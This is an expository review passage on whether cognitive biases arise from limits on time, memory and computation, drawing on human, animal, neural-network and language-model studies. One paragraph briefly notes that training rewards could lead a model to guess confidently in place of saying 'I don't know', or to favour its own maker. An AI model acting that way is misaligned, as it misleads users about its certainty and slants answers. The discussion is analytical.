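Halpern and colleagues show that first impressions can matter even with perfect memory, if reading evidence takes effort. Suppose each report triples the odds of whichever side it supports, and readers stop once they are 90 percent sure of either side. The first of four reports supports guilt and the other three support innocence. Someone who starts out 75 percent sure of guilt reaches 90 percent after one report and stops. Someone who starts out 75 percent sure of innocence reads three reports before reaching 90 percent. If the first reader had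 read all four, their probability of guilt would have fallen to 25 percent. Yet these readers are not overconfident. If their starting beliefs are accurate, they are right in 90 percent of the cases where they stop at 90 percent. Whether they count as biased depends on whether they are judged against the evidence they read or all the evidence they could have read.

### Sunk costs as a reminder

The sunk-cost fallacy is continuing a project because of what one has already spent on it. That money can't be recovered, so it should make no difference to someone who knows what the project is worth. In 2011 the economists Sandeep Baliga and Jeffrey Ely argued that past spending can still be useful to someone who has forgotten why they began.

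Suppose projects are worth anything from 0 to 100, with all values equally likely, and finishing one nearly always costs 20. An investor who knows a project's value starts it only if it is worth more than the starting cost plus 20. Started projects that cost 10 to start must therefore be worth over 30, and are worth 65 on average. Those that cost 40 to start must be worth over 60, and are worth 80 on average. Later, the investor has forgotten the values but remembers the starting costs, and finishing unexpectedly costs 70. The best decision is to abandon the project that cost 10 to start and finish the one that cost 40.

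Baliga and Ely tested this idea in an experiment. Without a memory limit, people were less willing to finish projects on which they had spent more, the opposite of the sunk-cost fallacy. When the experimenters restricted what people could remember, the effect reversed. This supports memory as one cause, but under the model, continuing isn't justified when the investor remembers the project's value perfectly. The model also assumes that the investor decided sensibly to start the project, since the starting cost of a randomly assigned project is no guide to its value.

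### Can limits explain confirmation bias?

Confirmation bias is the tendency to seek or interpret evidence in ways that favour existing beliefs. Habit, sticky memory states and early stopping can all produce something like it, but Brody, Friston and colleagues (2026) conclude in *The adaptive nature of confirmation bias* that existing work gives only limited insight into whether it is rational. They accept that repeating past choices is a simpler policy and that concentrating on one hypothesis may be more efficient, but they find it hard to derive confirmation bias from models of noise or small samples. Learning more from good outcomes than from bad ones can help, as it may for some trained agents, but only under certain patterns of reward, to which people don't always adapt. The review does not discuss finite-memory models such as Wilson's, which produce lasting first impressions without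 any special pattern of reward. However, those models describe how an agent stores evidence, not how it chooses which evidence to seek.

Brody and colleagues explain that choice in their own way, using the example of someone picking a newspaper to learn about future energy prices. Even ordinary probability can favour a like-minded source. Suppose a reader is 80 percent sure that prices will rise. If a neutral paper that is right 70 percent of the time predicts a fall, the reader should still think a rise 63 percent likely, so the reader will still forecast a rise whatever the paper predicts. Another paper leans towards predicting rises, doing so 95 percent of the time when prices are going to rise and 60 percent of the time when they are going to fall. If this paper predicts a fall, the reader should lower the probability of a rise to 33 percent. Following it reduces the reader's chance of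 error from 20 to 16 percent.

The paper's own derivation uses quantum probability, a mathematical framework in which two sources may have no joint distribution, so no table can give the probability of every pair of answers. In its main example, the best source moves steadily closer to the favoured hypothesis as the agent becomes more confident. If p is the probability of one hypothesis, each reading multiplies p(1 − p) by about 0.85, whichever answer the source gives, so uncertainty shrinks exponentially. The agent has to remember very little because its belief depends only on the latest answer and the number of readings so far.

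Newspapers probably do not fit this framework, because anyone can read two of them side by side and record how often each pair of predictions occurs. Both derivations also require the agent to change its mind when a like-minded source disagrees with it, so they can justify choosing a like-minded newspaper but not dismissing its reports when they contradict the reader's beliefs.

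## Which biases does the theory predict for every such agent, and which only for humans?

The assumptions used to derive a bias determine which agents should have it. If the derivation uses only limits on data, time, memory or precision, any learned agent with those limits should show the bias, provided it also has the procedure and experience that the derivation assumes. If the derivation needs human biology, evolved motives, concern for social standing or a human life span, the theory predicts the bias only for humans.

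This rule classifies explanations of biases, and a single bias can have several. A manager might continue a failing project because she has forgotten why she started it and takes the money already spent as a sign that it was promising. She might also continue because stopping would embarrass her in front of her colleagues. A machine with a poor memory could share the first reason but not the second.

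Evolutionary psychologists have made a similar distinction. *Adaptive Rationality* (Haselton, Bryant and colleagues, 2009) separates heuristics from biases that evolved because one kind of mistake did more harm than its opposite. Even supporters of the resource-rational approach accept that computational limits don't explain everything. When the political scientist Robert Axelrod asked why people eat too much sugar and fat after learning that it harms them, Griffiths replied in *Humans* that he didn't claim to explain all such behaviour. Appetite is an evolved motive, and a machine without it would have no reason to overeat.

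The table applies the rule to the main biases. It marks a bias as contested if both kinds of explanation are plausible or if its derivation needs strong extra assumptions. In the table, present bias means giving extra weight to immediate rewards, self-serving bias means judging oneself more favourably than the evidence warrants, and in-group bias means favouring members of one's own group. The predictions are for agents that have not learned from human text, because a language model could pick up any of these biases by imitation.

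| Bias | Limit that produces it | Who should show it | Measurable pattern | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anchoring | Time to adjust an estimate | General: agents that start from the given number and stop early | The pull weakens as the agent takes more steps | Extra steps make no difference |
| Availability | Few imagined or remembered outcomes | General: agents that consider high-stakes outcomes first | The agent overestimates extreme events more than equally common mild ones | Extreme and mild events get equal estimates |
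| Framing | Precision, or time to see that descriptions match | General: agents that encode amounts as described | The effect grows with noise and with the difficulty of matching the descriptions | The effect persists with exact amounts and an obvious match |
| Base-rate neglect and conservatism | Network size or memory | General: agents too small for the range of questions they face | The agent neglects whichever source told it less in training | Changing the training questions or the network's size has no effect |
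| Conjunction errors | Few samples | General: agents that sample detailed statements separately and less often | Errors occur mainly with unlikely events and fade with more samples | Errors are as common with likely events or many samples |
| Confirmation bias | Memory, or the effort of reading evidence | Contested: lasting first impressions are general, but protecting one's identity is human | Early evidence counts for less as memory grows | Order matters as much with ample memory and free evidence |
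| Sunk costs | Memory of why a project began | Contested: people also want to avoid looking wasteful | Past spending matters only when the agent has forgotten the project's value | Past spending matters as much with full records |
| Loss aversion | Precision, plus particular expectations about losses | Contested: people may also dislike losing | The effect disappears with exact amounts and time to calculate | A machine with both, and no extra penalty for losses in training, still refuses good bets |
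| Present bias | Accuracy of forecasts | Contested: people also face temptation and death | Better forecasts reduce impatience | Impatience is as strong when the agent knows exactly what it will get |
| Self-serving and in-group bias | None | Human-specific: they depend on evolved motives and social standing | Agents without such motives or matching rewards don't show them | Such an agent favours itself or its group |

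The last two columns matter most, because finding a bias in a machine is weak evidence about its cause. For instance, early stopping and selective accessibility both predict that an anchor will influence estimates, but only early stopping predicts that extra steps will reliably weaken its influence.

### The same kind of bias in different sizes

The table doesn't predict how strong each bias will be. *Understanding Human Intelligence through Human Limitations* (Griffiths, 2020) argues that human intelligence takes its form from three limits people face, and that machines may face these limits to a very different degree.

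The first limit is time, which restricts how much data a person can learn from. People have to learn to recognise a danger such as a tiger from few examples, because they would not survive thousands of encounters, and a lifetime provides less than a million hours of experience. By contrast, developers trained the language model GPT-3 on more than 400 billion tokens in 2020. Griffiths estimates that a person speaking without a break would need over 5,000 years to say that much. Life span also affects how long exploring is worthwhile. Trying an unfamiliar restaurant is more useful to someone who will have many chances to go back, so people should explore less as they age.

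The second limit is computation. Each person has one brain of fixed capacity, so people break problems into parts. The fastest human solvers of a Rubik's cube take around 50 moves, using methods that have intermediate goals and fit in a short booklet. A computer with a huge table of stored solutions needs at most 20 moves and no intermediate goals.

The third limit is communication. People can't copy the contents of one brain into another, so they rely on language, teaching and writing, whereas a machine can pass what it has learned directly to another machine. The limits also make each other worse, because a person short of time can do less with a fixed brain and can't easily use the computing power of other brains.

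If the theory is right, a machine may share a kind of bias with people but have much more or less of it. In the earlier anchoring example, an agent with a penalty of 0.1 per step stopped after 11 steps with an error of 0.43. With a penalty of 0.001 per step, the agent should stop after 31 steps with an error of 0.005. It would still be biased toward the anchor, but few experiments could detect the bias.

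Communication can remove a bias entirely. In the hot stove example, learners that gave up if their first payoff was 0 valued an option worth 0.5 at 0.375 on average. Four typical learners of this kind see six payoffs between them, three of them 1s. Pooling these payoffs gives 3/6 = 0.5, the correct value. Copies of a machine can pool their results this way far more easily than people can. But copying a machine also copies any bias it learned in training, so averaging the answers of a thousand copies doesn't reduce that bias.

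Some machines face limits much like ours. Griffiths's examples are software that has to adapt quickly to a new user from little data, and a space probe with limited power and a slow link to Earth. He also notes that all vertebrates share the three human limits, so general biases should be common in other animals.

### Impatience from poor forecasts

Many people would choose $100 today over $110 tomorrow, but would rather have $110 in 31 days than $100 in 30. If they could choose again on the thirtieth day, they would change their minds. *Myopia and Discounting* (Gabaix and Laibson, 2017) shows that an agent with no preference for earlier rewards can behave in much the same way if it forecasts the distant future less accurately than the near future. A common alternative explanation for this present bias is that immediate rewards are tempting, which would make it specific to humans, or at least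 to creatures with appetites.

Their agent imagines how much it will value a reward that is t days away. The result is the true value plus a random error whose variance grows in proportion to t. The agent then shrinks this result towards the average value of such rewards, as the buyer in the warehouse did with the scale's readings. If the average is zero, the agent's typical forecast is the true value multiplied by

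D(t) = 1 / (1 + αt)

where α is the variance that each day adds to the error, divided by the variance of the rewards' true values.

Suppose α is 0.1. A reward worth 12 that is five days away will typically seem worth 12/1.5 = 8, so the agent will take a reward worth 10 today instead. Twenty days earlier, the larger reward would have seemed worth 3.4 and the smaller one 3.3, so the agent would have preferred to wait for the larger one.

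As with other kinds of shrinkage, the direction of the error depends on what the agent expects. If rewards of this kind were worth 15 on average, the later one would seem worth 13 and the agent would wait for it. An agent with poor foresight is therefore impatient only about rewards that are better than it would have expected.

The forecasting explanation and the temptation explanation predict different behavior. People who expect to give in to temptation have a reason to restrict their own future choices, for example by putting money in an account they can't withdraw from until Christmas. Gabaix and Laibson's agent has no such reason, because its later forecasts will be better than its present ones. It should also become more patient with experience or time to think, and less patient when distracted.

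Some evidence fits these predictions. In an experiment by Blanchard and Hayden, monkeys making abstract choices on a computer seemed to discount later rewards by 10 percent per second, but the same monkeys discounted very little when the task resembled foraging. Liebman and Luttmer found that teaching older workers about the benefits of delaying their Social Security pensions reduced early retirement by four percentage points. However, some people choose accounts that lock their savings away, so temptation probably contributes too. Gabaix and Laibson say that their mechanism operates alongside ordinary present bias.

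### Biases from unequal costs of error

Smoke detectors often go off when someone burns toast, because their designers accept many false alarms to avoid missing a fire. Haselton and Nettle (2006), in *The Paranoid Optimist*, apply the same reasoning to evolved minds. According to their error management theory, if one kind of mistake consistently did more harm than its opposite over evolutionary history, natural selection should have favoured a bias towards the less harmful mistake.

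Suppose an animal sees something that might be a snake or a stick. To keep its average losses as low as possible, it should treat the object as a snake whenever

P(evidence | snake) / P(evidence | stick) > [P(stick) / P(snake)] × [cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss]

In Haselton and Nettle's example, there are nine sticks for every snake. If missing a snake is 50 times as harmful as a false alarm, the animal should flee when the likelihood ratio of snake to stick exceeds 9 × 1/50 = 0.18. It should therefore flee even if a stick is five times as likely as a snake to produce the evidence.

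Haselton and Nettle call any threshold other than 1 a bias, but that definition also counts the correct use of base rates as a bias. If the two mistakes were equally harmful, the threshold would be 9, because sticks are much more common than snakes.

The theory covers a wide range of findings. People judge approaching sounds to be closer than receding sounds at the same distance. They overestimate how often electric shocks follow pictures of snakes, but not how often they follow pictures of damaged electrical outlets. Many animals avoid a food after it makes them ill once, but vampire bats, which drink fresh blood from live hosts, don't learn such aversions.

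Haselton and Nettle explain in-group bias in the same way. For our ancestors, failing to notice an outsider's hostile intentions could be fatal, while wrongly suspecting an outsider did little harm. Unfounded suspicion within the group did more harm because it caused conflict with people they depended on. Overconfidence could have evolved because trying and failing often does less harm than missing an opportunity. This should make people optimistic mainly about things they control, and people do think they are less likely than average to have a car accident when driving, but not when they are passengers.

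On this account the biases are mostly specific to humans, because their content comes from dangers and opportunities in our evolutionary past. A machine has no such reason to fear snakes more than electrical outlets. Optimism is less clearly specific to humans, because Griffiths describes how it can be derived from a limit on planning. Someone choosing a twenty-year career who can plan only five years ahead may do better by overestimating the chance of good outcomes. With accurate estimates, they might reject a risky path whose main rewards come after the fifth year. A machine that plans only a few steps ahead could benefit from optimism for the same reason.

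An agent can favour the less harmful error without holding false beliefs. At the threshold in the snake example, the probability of a snake is 2 percent. An animal that knew this and could weigh the harms would flee while believing the object was probably a stick. McKay and Efferson therefore distinguish biased behaviour from biased belief. They argue that the theory's new claim, that inaccurate beliefs can be useful because they lead to safer behaviour, holds only if the capacity to form accurate beliefs is limited. Johnson and colleagues (2013) similarly describe these biases as the best way to manage errors under cognitive and evolutionary constraints, and regard them as a general feature of life.

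Training rewards could produce such biases in a machine. In the earlier crate example, the scale reading was 120 kilograms and the best estimate was 110. If a network's training penalises each kilogram of underestimation nine times as heavily as a kilogram of overestimation, the guess with the lowest expected penalty is 119 kilograms, which is too high 90 percent of the time. An agent that scores a point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know" should learn to guess even when it has almost no idea. If human raters preferred answers that praised the company that made the model, the model could learn something like an in-group bias.

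Training that penalizes some mistakes more than others could give a machine nearly any bias, including ones that people don't have. The bias depends on the machine's rewards, and reversing the penalties should reverse it. Evolutionary psychologists have to infer from indirect evidence which mistakes were most harmful to our ancestors, but an experimenter can set a network's penalties directly. Penalties that come from human raters' preferences are harder to know exactly.

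### Can the theory fit any behaviour?

A theorist who wants to explain behaviour as rational can usually adjust assumptions about the agent's initial beliefs, the data it has seen and its goals. Lieder and Griffiths point out that resource-rational models also let the theorist adjust assumptions about the resources available to the agent and the penalty for using them. Several commentaries published with their article argue that this makes the theory too flexible.

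Bates, Sims and Jacobs object that nothing constrains which resource a theorist may treat as limited. Models of decision-making assume that people save time, models of memory that they save storage, and models of language that they save communication effort. A theorist who can choose a new limit for each finding can end up with just-so stories. Bates and colleagues propose using the same limit everywhere, the amount of information that a mental system can carry. Ma and Woodford add that even models of the same resource differ. Some give the agent a fixed amount, while others let it use more with a penalty that increases with use, and these predict different responses when the environment changes.

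Davis and Marcus argue that, in the extreme, the claim that people are optimal within their limits is meaningless, because the way the brain is built constrains everything it does. They also cite errors that seem too harmful to be good trade-offs, such as parachutists who forget to pull the ripcord and people who die taking selfies.

Theorists can have a lot of freedom in explaining an illusion, as one example from the exchange shows. Mandelbaum and colleagues describe an experiment where people lifted a 250-gram box, then lifted it again stacked with two 30-gram boxes of the same size. The single box felt heavier than the whole stack, even though the stack included that box. Lieder and Griffiths reply that people might estimate volume and density separately, shrink each estimate towards a typical value, and multiply the results.

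Suppose the typical volume is 2 boxes and the typical density is 175 grams per box. If people give a weight of 0.5 to both the volume and the density they perceive, the single box should seem to weigh 319 grams and the stack 348, which is the correct order. If the weight on volume is only 0.2, the single box should seem to weigh 383 grams and the stack 306, which reproduces the illusion. Because the model can predict either result, the explanation is convincing only if separate evidence shows that people trust their perception of volume so little.

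Lieder and Griffiths answer the general objection by saying that researchers must either base an assumed limit on evidence or test it. They think that different mental systems have different limits, so a single measure of information can't replace all of those limits. They also think that occasional disasters don't refute a resource-rational model, because a procedure can be the best on average and still fail badly in some situations.

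This reply is reasonable but doesn't fully answer the objection. A rule that limits must rest on evidence is only as strong as that evidence, and the two fits of the anchoring model to the same memory experiment implied very different increases in the penalty for each step. Lieder and Griffiths also suggest that human memory may suit the environment in which it evolved better than the modern world. That may be true, but it gives theorists another assumption to adjust. Szollosi and Newell warn that a model can account for almost anything if theorists can attribute errors to strategies that evolved for some earlier environment.

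Some behaviour is hard to explain with any of these limits. In a 1975 study by Batson, people who believed that Jesus was the son of God read a fabricated news report that archaeologists had found letters showing that the Bible was fraudulent. Those who accepted the report came to believe more strongly that Jesus was divine. An agent short of time or memory might change its belief too little, but these people changed theirs in the wrong direction. Lieder and Griffiths cite rational models of such reactions. Mandelbaum and colleagues had already objected that in such models, people conclude that the source is unreliable, which doesn't fit readers who accepted the report. A more natural explanation is that these readers were protecting an identity, which would make this form of confirmation bias specific to humans.

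Researchers can make the predictions in the table harder to adjust after the fact by fixing an agent's limits before they see its answers. With a network, they can choose its size, its training questions and the number of steps it takes, then check whether the bias changes as predicted. They can also require one limit to explain several errors. For example, if an agent's estimates of single events suggest that it uses ten samples per question, its conjunction errors should be about as frequent as ten samples would produce.

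## Do animals and neural networks that never saw human text show these biases?

Neither a hummingbird nor a neural network trained only on artificial slot machines can have learned a bias from human text. But animals share ancestors with us, so a monkey and a person may have the same bias because both inherited it, whether or not a limit on computation produced it. This explanation is less likely for more distantly related species. A network trained from scratch on made-up problems has no ancestors, appetites or reputation, but its designers choose its problems and rewards, and either choice can create a bias.

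### Choices that shift when a worse option appears

Suppose someone is choosing between a cheap flat and a large one, and a third flat comes on the market that is smaller and more expensive than the cheap one. In experiments of this kind, people tend to move towards the option that is better than the new one in every respect, which here is the cheap flat. Psychologists call this the decoy effect. It is a bias because nobody should want the third flat, so it shouldn't affect the choice between the other two. A limit on computation might explain the effect, because comparing options with each other can take less work than giving each one an absolute value.

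In *Irrational choices in hummingbird foraging behaviour*, Bateson, Healy and Hurly (2002) tested 16 wild rufous hummingbirds in Alberta for the decoy effect. Each bird fed from a plate with 18 small wells of sugar water, where coloured rings marked the type of "flower". The target flower was sweeter, and the competitor held more nectar. The decoy was less sweet and held less nectar than the target, but it was sweeter than the competitor. Each bird was given a plate with two types and a plate with three, and the researchers counted its last 100 visits to each plate.

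| Flower | Nectar (microlitres) | Sugar | Estimated energy gain (joules per second) | Visits, two types | Visits, three types |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target | 15 | 40% | 81.9 | 41% | 28% |
| Competitor | 45 | 30% | 92.0 | 59% | 54% |
| Decoy | 10 | 35% | 59.5 | – | 17% |

If the decoy had drawn visits from the other two options in proportion to their popularity, the target would have kept 34 percent and the competitor 49 percent. Instead, the birds' preferences shifted towards the competitor, whereas people's shift towards the target. A code adapted to the range of amounts should also have produced a shift towards the target, because the decoy widened the range of volumes from 15–45 to 10–45 microlitres and left the range of sweetness unchanged. This should have made the competitor's advantage in volume look smaller.

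Bateson and colleagues suggest that the birds may have attended only to volume, which varied far more than sweetness. By volume alone, the decoy is most like the target, so it would take visits mostly from the target. That can't fully explain the result, because six birds visited the competitor more often in absolute terms once the decoy was there. The effect was modest, and the birds' average ranking of the flowers still matched the flowers' energy value. In a follow-up that Sanides describes in The Scientist, the same team added different extra flowers, which drew birds towards the target, as decoys do with people.

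The slime mould *Physarum polycephalum* is a single cell with no brain. National Geographic's *Brainless slime mould makes decisions like humans* describes how Tanya Latty and Madeleine Beekman offered slime moulds a choice between a patch of 3 percent oatmeal in the dark and a patch of 5 percent oatmeal in bright light, which can damage them. The moulds chose each equally often. When the researchers added a patch of 1 percent oatmeal in the dark, about 80 percent of the moulds chose the 3 percent patch and about 20 percent chose the 5 percent patch. This shift toward the 3 percent patch, which was as dark as the new patch and had more food, is in the same direction as the human bias. According to Scientific American's *Think you're sometimes irrational?*, it occurred in moulds that the researchers had starved.

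*Collective Irrationality and Positive Feedback* (Nicolis, Zabzina and colleagues, 2011) shows that a slime mould's apparent preferences among food patches can change when another patch is added, even if the mould doesn't compare options as people do. When part of a mould reaches food, the tubes leading there widen, more fluid flows through them, and they widen further. In a mathematical model of this feedback, small early differences can determine which patch the mould commits to. The number of patches changes how strong the feedback must be for this to happen, so adding a patch changes the mould's apparent preferences even though the value of each patch stays fixed. Depending on the model's settings, commitment to the best of three patches ranges from 36 percent, compared with 32 percent for each of the two poorer ones, to 96 percent. House-hunting ants recruit nestmates through a weaker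 feedback, and their preferences stay stable when the number of options grows, so whether a simple biological system shows the shift depends on the procedure it uses to choose.

A decoy may also change the animal's state. A bird that visits poor flowers takes in less energy, and a hungrier bird may have good reason to choose differently. Schuck-Paim, Pompilio and Kacelnik found that decoy effects in starlings depended on differences in the birds' state. Hemingway (2021) lists further decoy effects in frogs and fish, but says the conditions that produce them are poorly understood. A slime mould's behaviour also comes much more from evolution than from training. These experiments make it plausible that many limited agents judge options by their context, but they don't show that such agents err in the same direction as humans.

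### Waiting because one has already waited

*Sunk costs account for rats' decisions on an intertemporal foraging task* (Wikenheiser and Redish, 2012) described the evidence for sunk-cost effects in non-human species as mixed at best. In 2018, Sweis and colleagues reported the effect in mice, rats and people on closely matched tasks. In the rodent version, 32 mice and 10 rats looked for food in a maze called Restaurant Row, which had four counters, each with its own flavour (Smithsonian Magazine, *Mice and men struggle to abandon their best laid plans*). At each counter, the pitch of a tone indicated how long the animal would have to wait, up to 30 seconds. The animal could skip the offer or enter a waiting area, where the countdown began, and it could still leave before the food came. Each session had a time limit, so a long wait at one counter meant less food from the others. In the human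 version, people had 30 minutes to collect four-second video clips from four categories, and a download bar replaced the tone (*Sensitivity to Sunk Costs Depends on Attention to the Delay*).

The crucial comparison is between animals with the same time left to wait. An animal that accepts a 15-second offer and waits 5 seconds has 10 seconds left, as does one that accepts a 25-second offer and waits 15. All three species were more likely to stay in the second case, where they had already waited longer.

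Ott, Masset and colleagues (2021) object in *Apparent sunk cost effect in rational agents* that the two cases differ in more than the time already spent. They compare the animals to an economist who joins a long coffee queue only when she badly wants coffee. If she is more likely to stay after a long wait, that may be because she wanted the coffee more from the start.

In their model, the time an animal is willing to wait for a flavour varies from visit to visit, with an average of 18 seconds and a standard deviation of 5. The animal accepts an offer only if it is willing to wait that long, so its willingness averages 20.3 seconds when it accepts a 15-second offer and 27.3 seconds when it accepts a 25-second offer. Willingness then drifts up and down at random, and the animal leaves if it falls below the time remaining. With 10 seconds to go, animals that accepted the longer offer are usually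 further from leaving, although time already spent is not a factor in the model's decision rule.

Redish, Abram and colleagues, including Sweis, tested this reply in *Sunk cost sensitivity during change-of-mind decisions* (2022) by simulating an agent that accepts every offer. The pattern was just as strong, so they concluded that selection at the entrance doesn't cause it. They attribute it to the model's rule for leaving, which they think takes into account the time already spent. But selection still happens during the wait. Agents with low willingness to wait can leave soon after they enter, and those still waiting after 15 seconds are disproportionately ones whose willingness has drifted upwards. Ott and colleagues had described this second kind of selection too.

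The comparison with real animals is a better argument. When Redish and colleagues fitted the model to 208 mice and several groups of rats, it could match the apparent sunk-cost effect only by mispredicting other parts of their waiting behaviour. That counts against this model, but a different model of changing motivation might do better. A cleaner test would hold an animal for a randomly chosen time after it accepts an offer, then open the exit with 10 seconds of waiting left, so that time spent would not depend on how much the animal wanted the food. *Parametric shift from rational to irrational decisions in mice* reports a sunk-cost effect in lever pressing, but it also compares animals by how much they have already invested, so that effect may likewise reflect how much they wanted the food.

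Even if the effect is real, forgetting is not an obvious cause. The tone continuously signals how much waiting time is left, and each location always serves the same flavour, so a rodent has little need to use the time it has already waited as a reminder of what the reward is worth. The effect does depend on information, since it disappeared in people who paid less attention to the countdown because they had to watch for a button changing colour, and it was weaker in rodents that could predict the delay before they arrived.

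### Monkeys that trade

In *How Basic Are Behavioral Biases?*, Chen, Lakshminarayanan and Santos (2006) taught six adult capuchin monkeys to trade small aluminium discs for food. In each session, a monkey had 12 chances to trade, each with one of two experimenters standing on opposite sides of its chamber. When the researchers changed the price of a food and the monkeys' budgets, the monkeys adjusted their purchases consistently, as the theory of choice requires.

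The researchers then separated what an experimenter showed from what the monkey received. For example, one experimenter might show one piece of food and sometimes hand over two, while the other showed two pieces and sometimes handed over one. If both give the same amounts equally often, a monkey that cares only about how much food it gets should have no preference. The monkeys strongly preferred the experimenter who sometimes gave more than was shown. Chen and colleagues also concluded that losses counted for more than equal gains. They suggested that loss aversion is innate, because the monkeys had never traded before.

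Imprecise perception doesn't explain this result well, since a monkey can easily tell one piece of food from two. If the researchers' reading is right, the monkeys judge food against what they have just seen and dislike getting less. But people and capuchins may both have inherited that dislike from their common ancestor, which lived about 40 million years ago. Evidence from more distant species is less favourable. John Kagel and colleagues had found that rats and pigeons mostly obeyed expected utility theory, and that prospect theory didn't explain their departures from it. Chen and colleagues reply that those animals only chose between levers, a task probably too simple to produce framing effects.

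The capuchin result also has another possible explanation besides loss aversion. Silberberg, Roma and colleagues (2008) ran three experiments with monkeys and people and attributed the original findings to differences in how soon the food arrived. If taking a piece away makes the monkey wait longer, a monkey that simply wants its food sooner will avoid the experimenter who does this.

People often think more highly of a product when it costs more, but Catapano, Buttrick and colleagues found no such tendency in capuchin monkeys (*Capuchin monkeys do not show human-like pricing effects*, 2014). This is what we would expect if the effect depends on experience of human markets, where expensive things are often better.

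### What networks learn from made-up problems

With a network, an experimenter can remove shared ancestry as well as human text. *Meta-Learned Models of Cognition* (Binz, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2023) explains what to expect from a network trained on many small, randomly generated learning problems. Suppose the network sees a few observations and must assign a probability to each possible next one. Its score is the logarithm of the probability it gave to the one that occurred. No method can achieve a better average score over all the problems than Bayes' rule with the correct prior. Training for a high score therefore pushes the network towards Bayesian answers, although nobody programs the rule into it.

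In their example, a biologist finds three insects from a new species, measuring 16, 12 and 15 centimetres. Across species the average length is 10 centimetres with a standard deviation of 3, and within a species the standard deviation is 2. The three insects average 14.3 centimetres, but the best Bayesian prediction for the next one is 13.8, because unusually large species are rare. A network trained on simulated species gave predictions very close to the Bayesian ones. So a network that never saw human text learns to pull its estimates towards the average, as the buyer with the noisy scale does, and it will underestimate species that really are large. Given what the learner expects, limited data alone is enough to produce this bias.

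The result holds only if the network is large enough to represent the Bayesian answers and training finds them, which no theorem guarantees. Networks that are too small can neglect base rates or fall back on simple heuristics. An experimenter can therefore test whether a bias fades as the network gets closer to the ideal. If a nearly ideal network still shows the bias, lack of computation isn't the cause.

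### Learning more from good surprises than from bad ones

*In-context learning agents are asymmetric belief updaters* (Schubert, Jagadish and colleagues, 2024) makes this kind of comparison for a form of optimism. Its basic task has four casinos with two slot machines each. Each machine has either a 25 or a 75 percent chance of paying 50 cents, and otherwise pays nothing. The player visits each casino 24 times, picks one machine per visit, and sees only what that machine pays. The goal is to win as much as possible.

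To describe how a player learns, the researchers fitted a standard rule to its choices:

new value = old value + α × (payoff − old value)

The part in brackets is the surprise, and the player adds a fraction of it, the learning rate α, to its estimate. The rule has one rate for good surprises, α⁺, and another for bad ones, α⁻. A second formula makes the player more likely to choose the machine with the higher value. The researchers then looked for the rates that best predicted the choices.

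They ran the task 50 times with Claude v1.3, an early language model that newer versions have since replaced. The fitted learning rates were 0.87 for good surprises and 0.10 for bad ones. If a player with these rates valued a machine at 25 cents, a win would raise that value to about 47 cents, while a loss would lower it only to 22.5 cents. After many plays, the player would on average estimate that a machine with a 25 percent chance of paying out had a 74 percent chance, and that one with a 75 percent chance had a 96 percent chance. The player would still value the better machine more highly, so it could choose well despite overestimating both. Claude v1.3 improved with practice about as much as people had in an earlier study by Lefebvre and colleagues. People's learning rates were also higher for good surprises than for bad ones, but the difference was smaller.

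In a second task, the player also saw what the other machine would have paid. Claude v1.3 again learned more from good surprises about the machine it had chosen, but it learned more from bad surprises about the other machine. Both tendencies favour the choice already made, which is a form of confirmation bias. A rule with one learning rate for confirming results and one for disconfirming results fitted better than a rule with four separate rates. In a third task, someone else played on half of the visits. The model's learning rates for its own plays were 0.35 for good surprises and 0.08 for bad ones, but a single rate was enough for the other player's results. Chambon and colleagues had found both patterns in people.

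Claude v1.3 was trained on a vast amount of human writing, so it might have learned the asymmetry from that text. To test whether the pattern can arise without it, Schubert and colleagues trained small networks from scratch on slot machines alone. The networks were transformers, the type of network used in language models. They received their previous choice, its payoff and basic facts about the visit, such as which casino they were in. In each round of training, each machine's chance of paying was redrawn evenly between 0 and 100 percent, and the networks were rewarded for their winnings. The researchers then froze the networks' weights and gave them the same three tasks.

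These networks won more than people or Claude v1.3, and they showed all three patterns: optimism about their own choices, pessimism about the machine they didn't choose, and no asymmetry when they had no control. So the patterns can arise without human text, human biology or a shortage of computing power, though any of these may contribute to them in people or language models. People and these networks both have to earn rewards while learning from a few noisy results.

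Schubert and colleagues conclude that asymmetric learning is rational in these tasks. Their training, however, reduced the weight of a reward by a fifth for each step of delay, so a reward ten visits ahead counted for only about a tenth as much as an immediate one. This gives an agent less reason to explore and more reason to stay with a machine that is already giving rewards. If later rewards counted for more, the near-optimal strategy might be less asymmetric.

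A more basic problem is that the researchers inferred the networks' estimates from choices instead of observing them, and a habit of repeating choices can look the same as asymmetric learning. A player that ignores payoffs and repeats its last choice 90 percent of the time will usually play the same machine again after a loss, and the fitted rule can account for this only by giving losses little weight. The same habit could explain the other two results. A player that keeps playing the same machine when the other would have paid appears to ignore good news about the other machine, and someone else's plays may create no habit.

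Sugawara and Katahira (2021) showed with simulations that fitting a learning rule that leaves out repetition can produce a false asymmetry. When they included both repetition and asymmetric learning, repetition better explained people's choices in their own online experiment. Asymmetric learning held up in only one of two older datasets where researchers had reported it. Schubert and colleagues fitted rules with no term for repetition, and they acknowledge that some other process might produce the pattern.

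If the apparent optimism comes from repetition, it may not involve a mistaken belief. A player may know that its machine pays 75 percent of the time and stay after a loss because the alternative is worse. Researchers could check by training a network to state each machine's chance of paying as well as to choose. If the stated chances were accurate but the learning rates fitted to its choices were still lopsided, the fitted rule would be making an accurate network look optimistic.

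## Which human biases do language models show?

Binz and Schulz (2023) were among the first to run psychology experiments on a language model. GPT-3 handled many classic word problems about as well as people, but it shared some of their errors. In the Linda problem, for example, it judged a woman more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller. Small changes to a problem could also make its answers much worse. Hagendorff and colleagues (2023) then gave a series of OpenAI models puzzles with a tempting wrong answer. Up to GPT-3, larger models gave that answer more often, but ChatGPT mostly avoided it. Later researchers have therefore tested many models at once.

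### Surveys of many biases

Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs*, ran 30,000 tests for 30 biases on 20 models and found every bias in at least some of the models. Finding a bias in some models is a low standard, because a test that wrongly reports a bias one time in 20 has a 64 percent chance of reporting a non-existent bias in at least one of 20 independent models.

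Some tests designed for people also mean something different when given to a language model. To measure optimism, Malberg and colleagues ask a model how likely a good or bad event is to happen to an unnamed person, and then to the model itself. People who think they are less likely than others to fall ill may be too optimistic, but a language model that gives this answer is right because it cannot fall ill.

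*The Bias is in the Details* (Knipper, Knipper et al., 2025) reports 2.8 million answers from 45 models to 220 scenarios covering eight biases. The models gave the answer the bias predicts in 17.8 to 57.3 percent of cases. These figures are hard to interpret without a baseline, because a model that chose at random between two answers would match the bias half the time.

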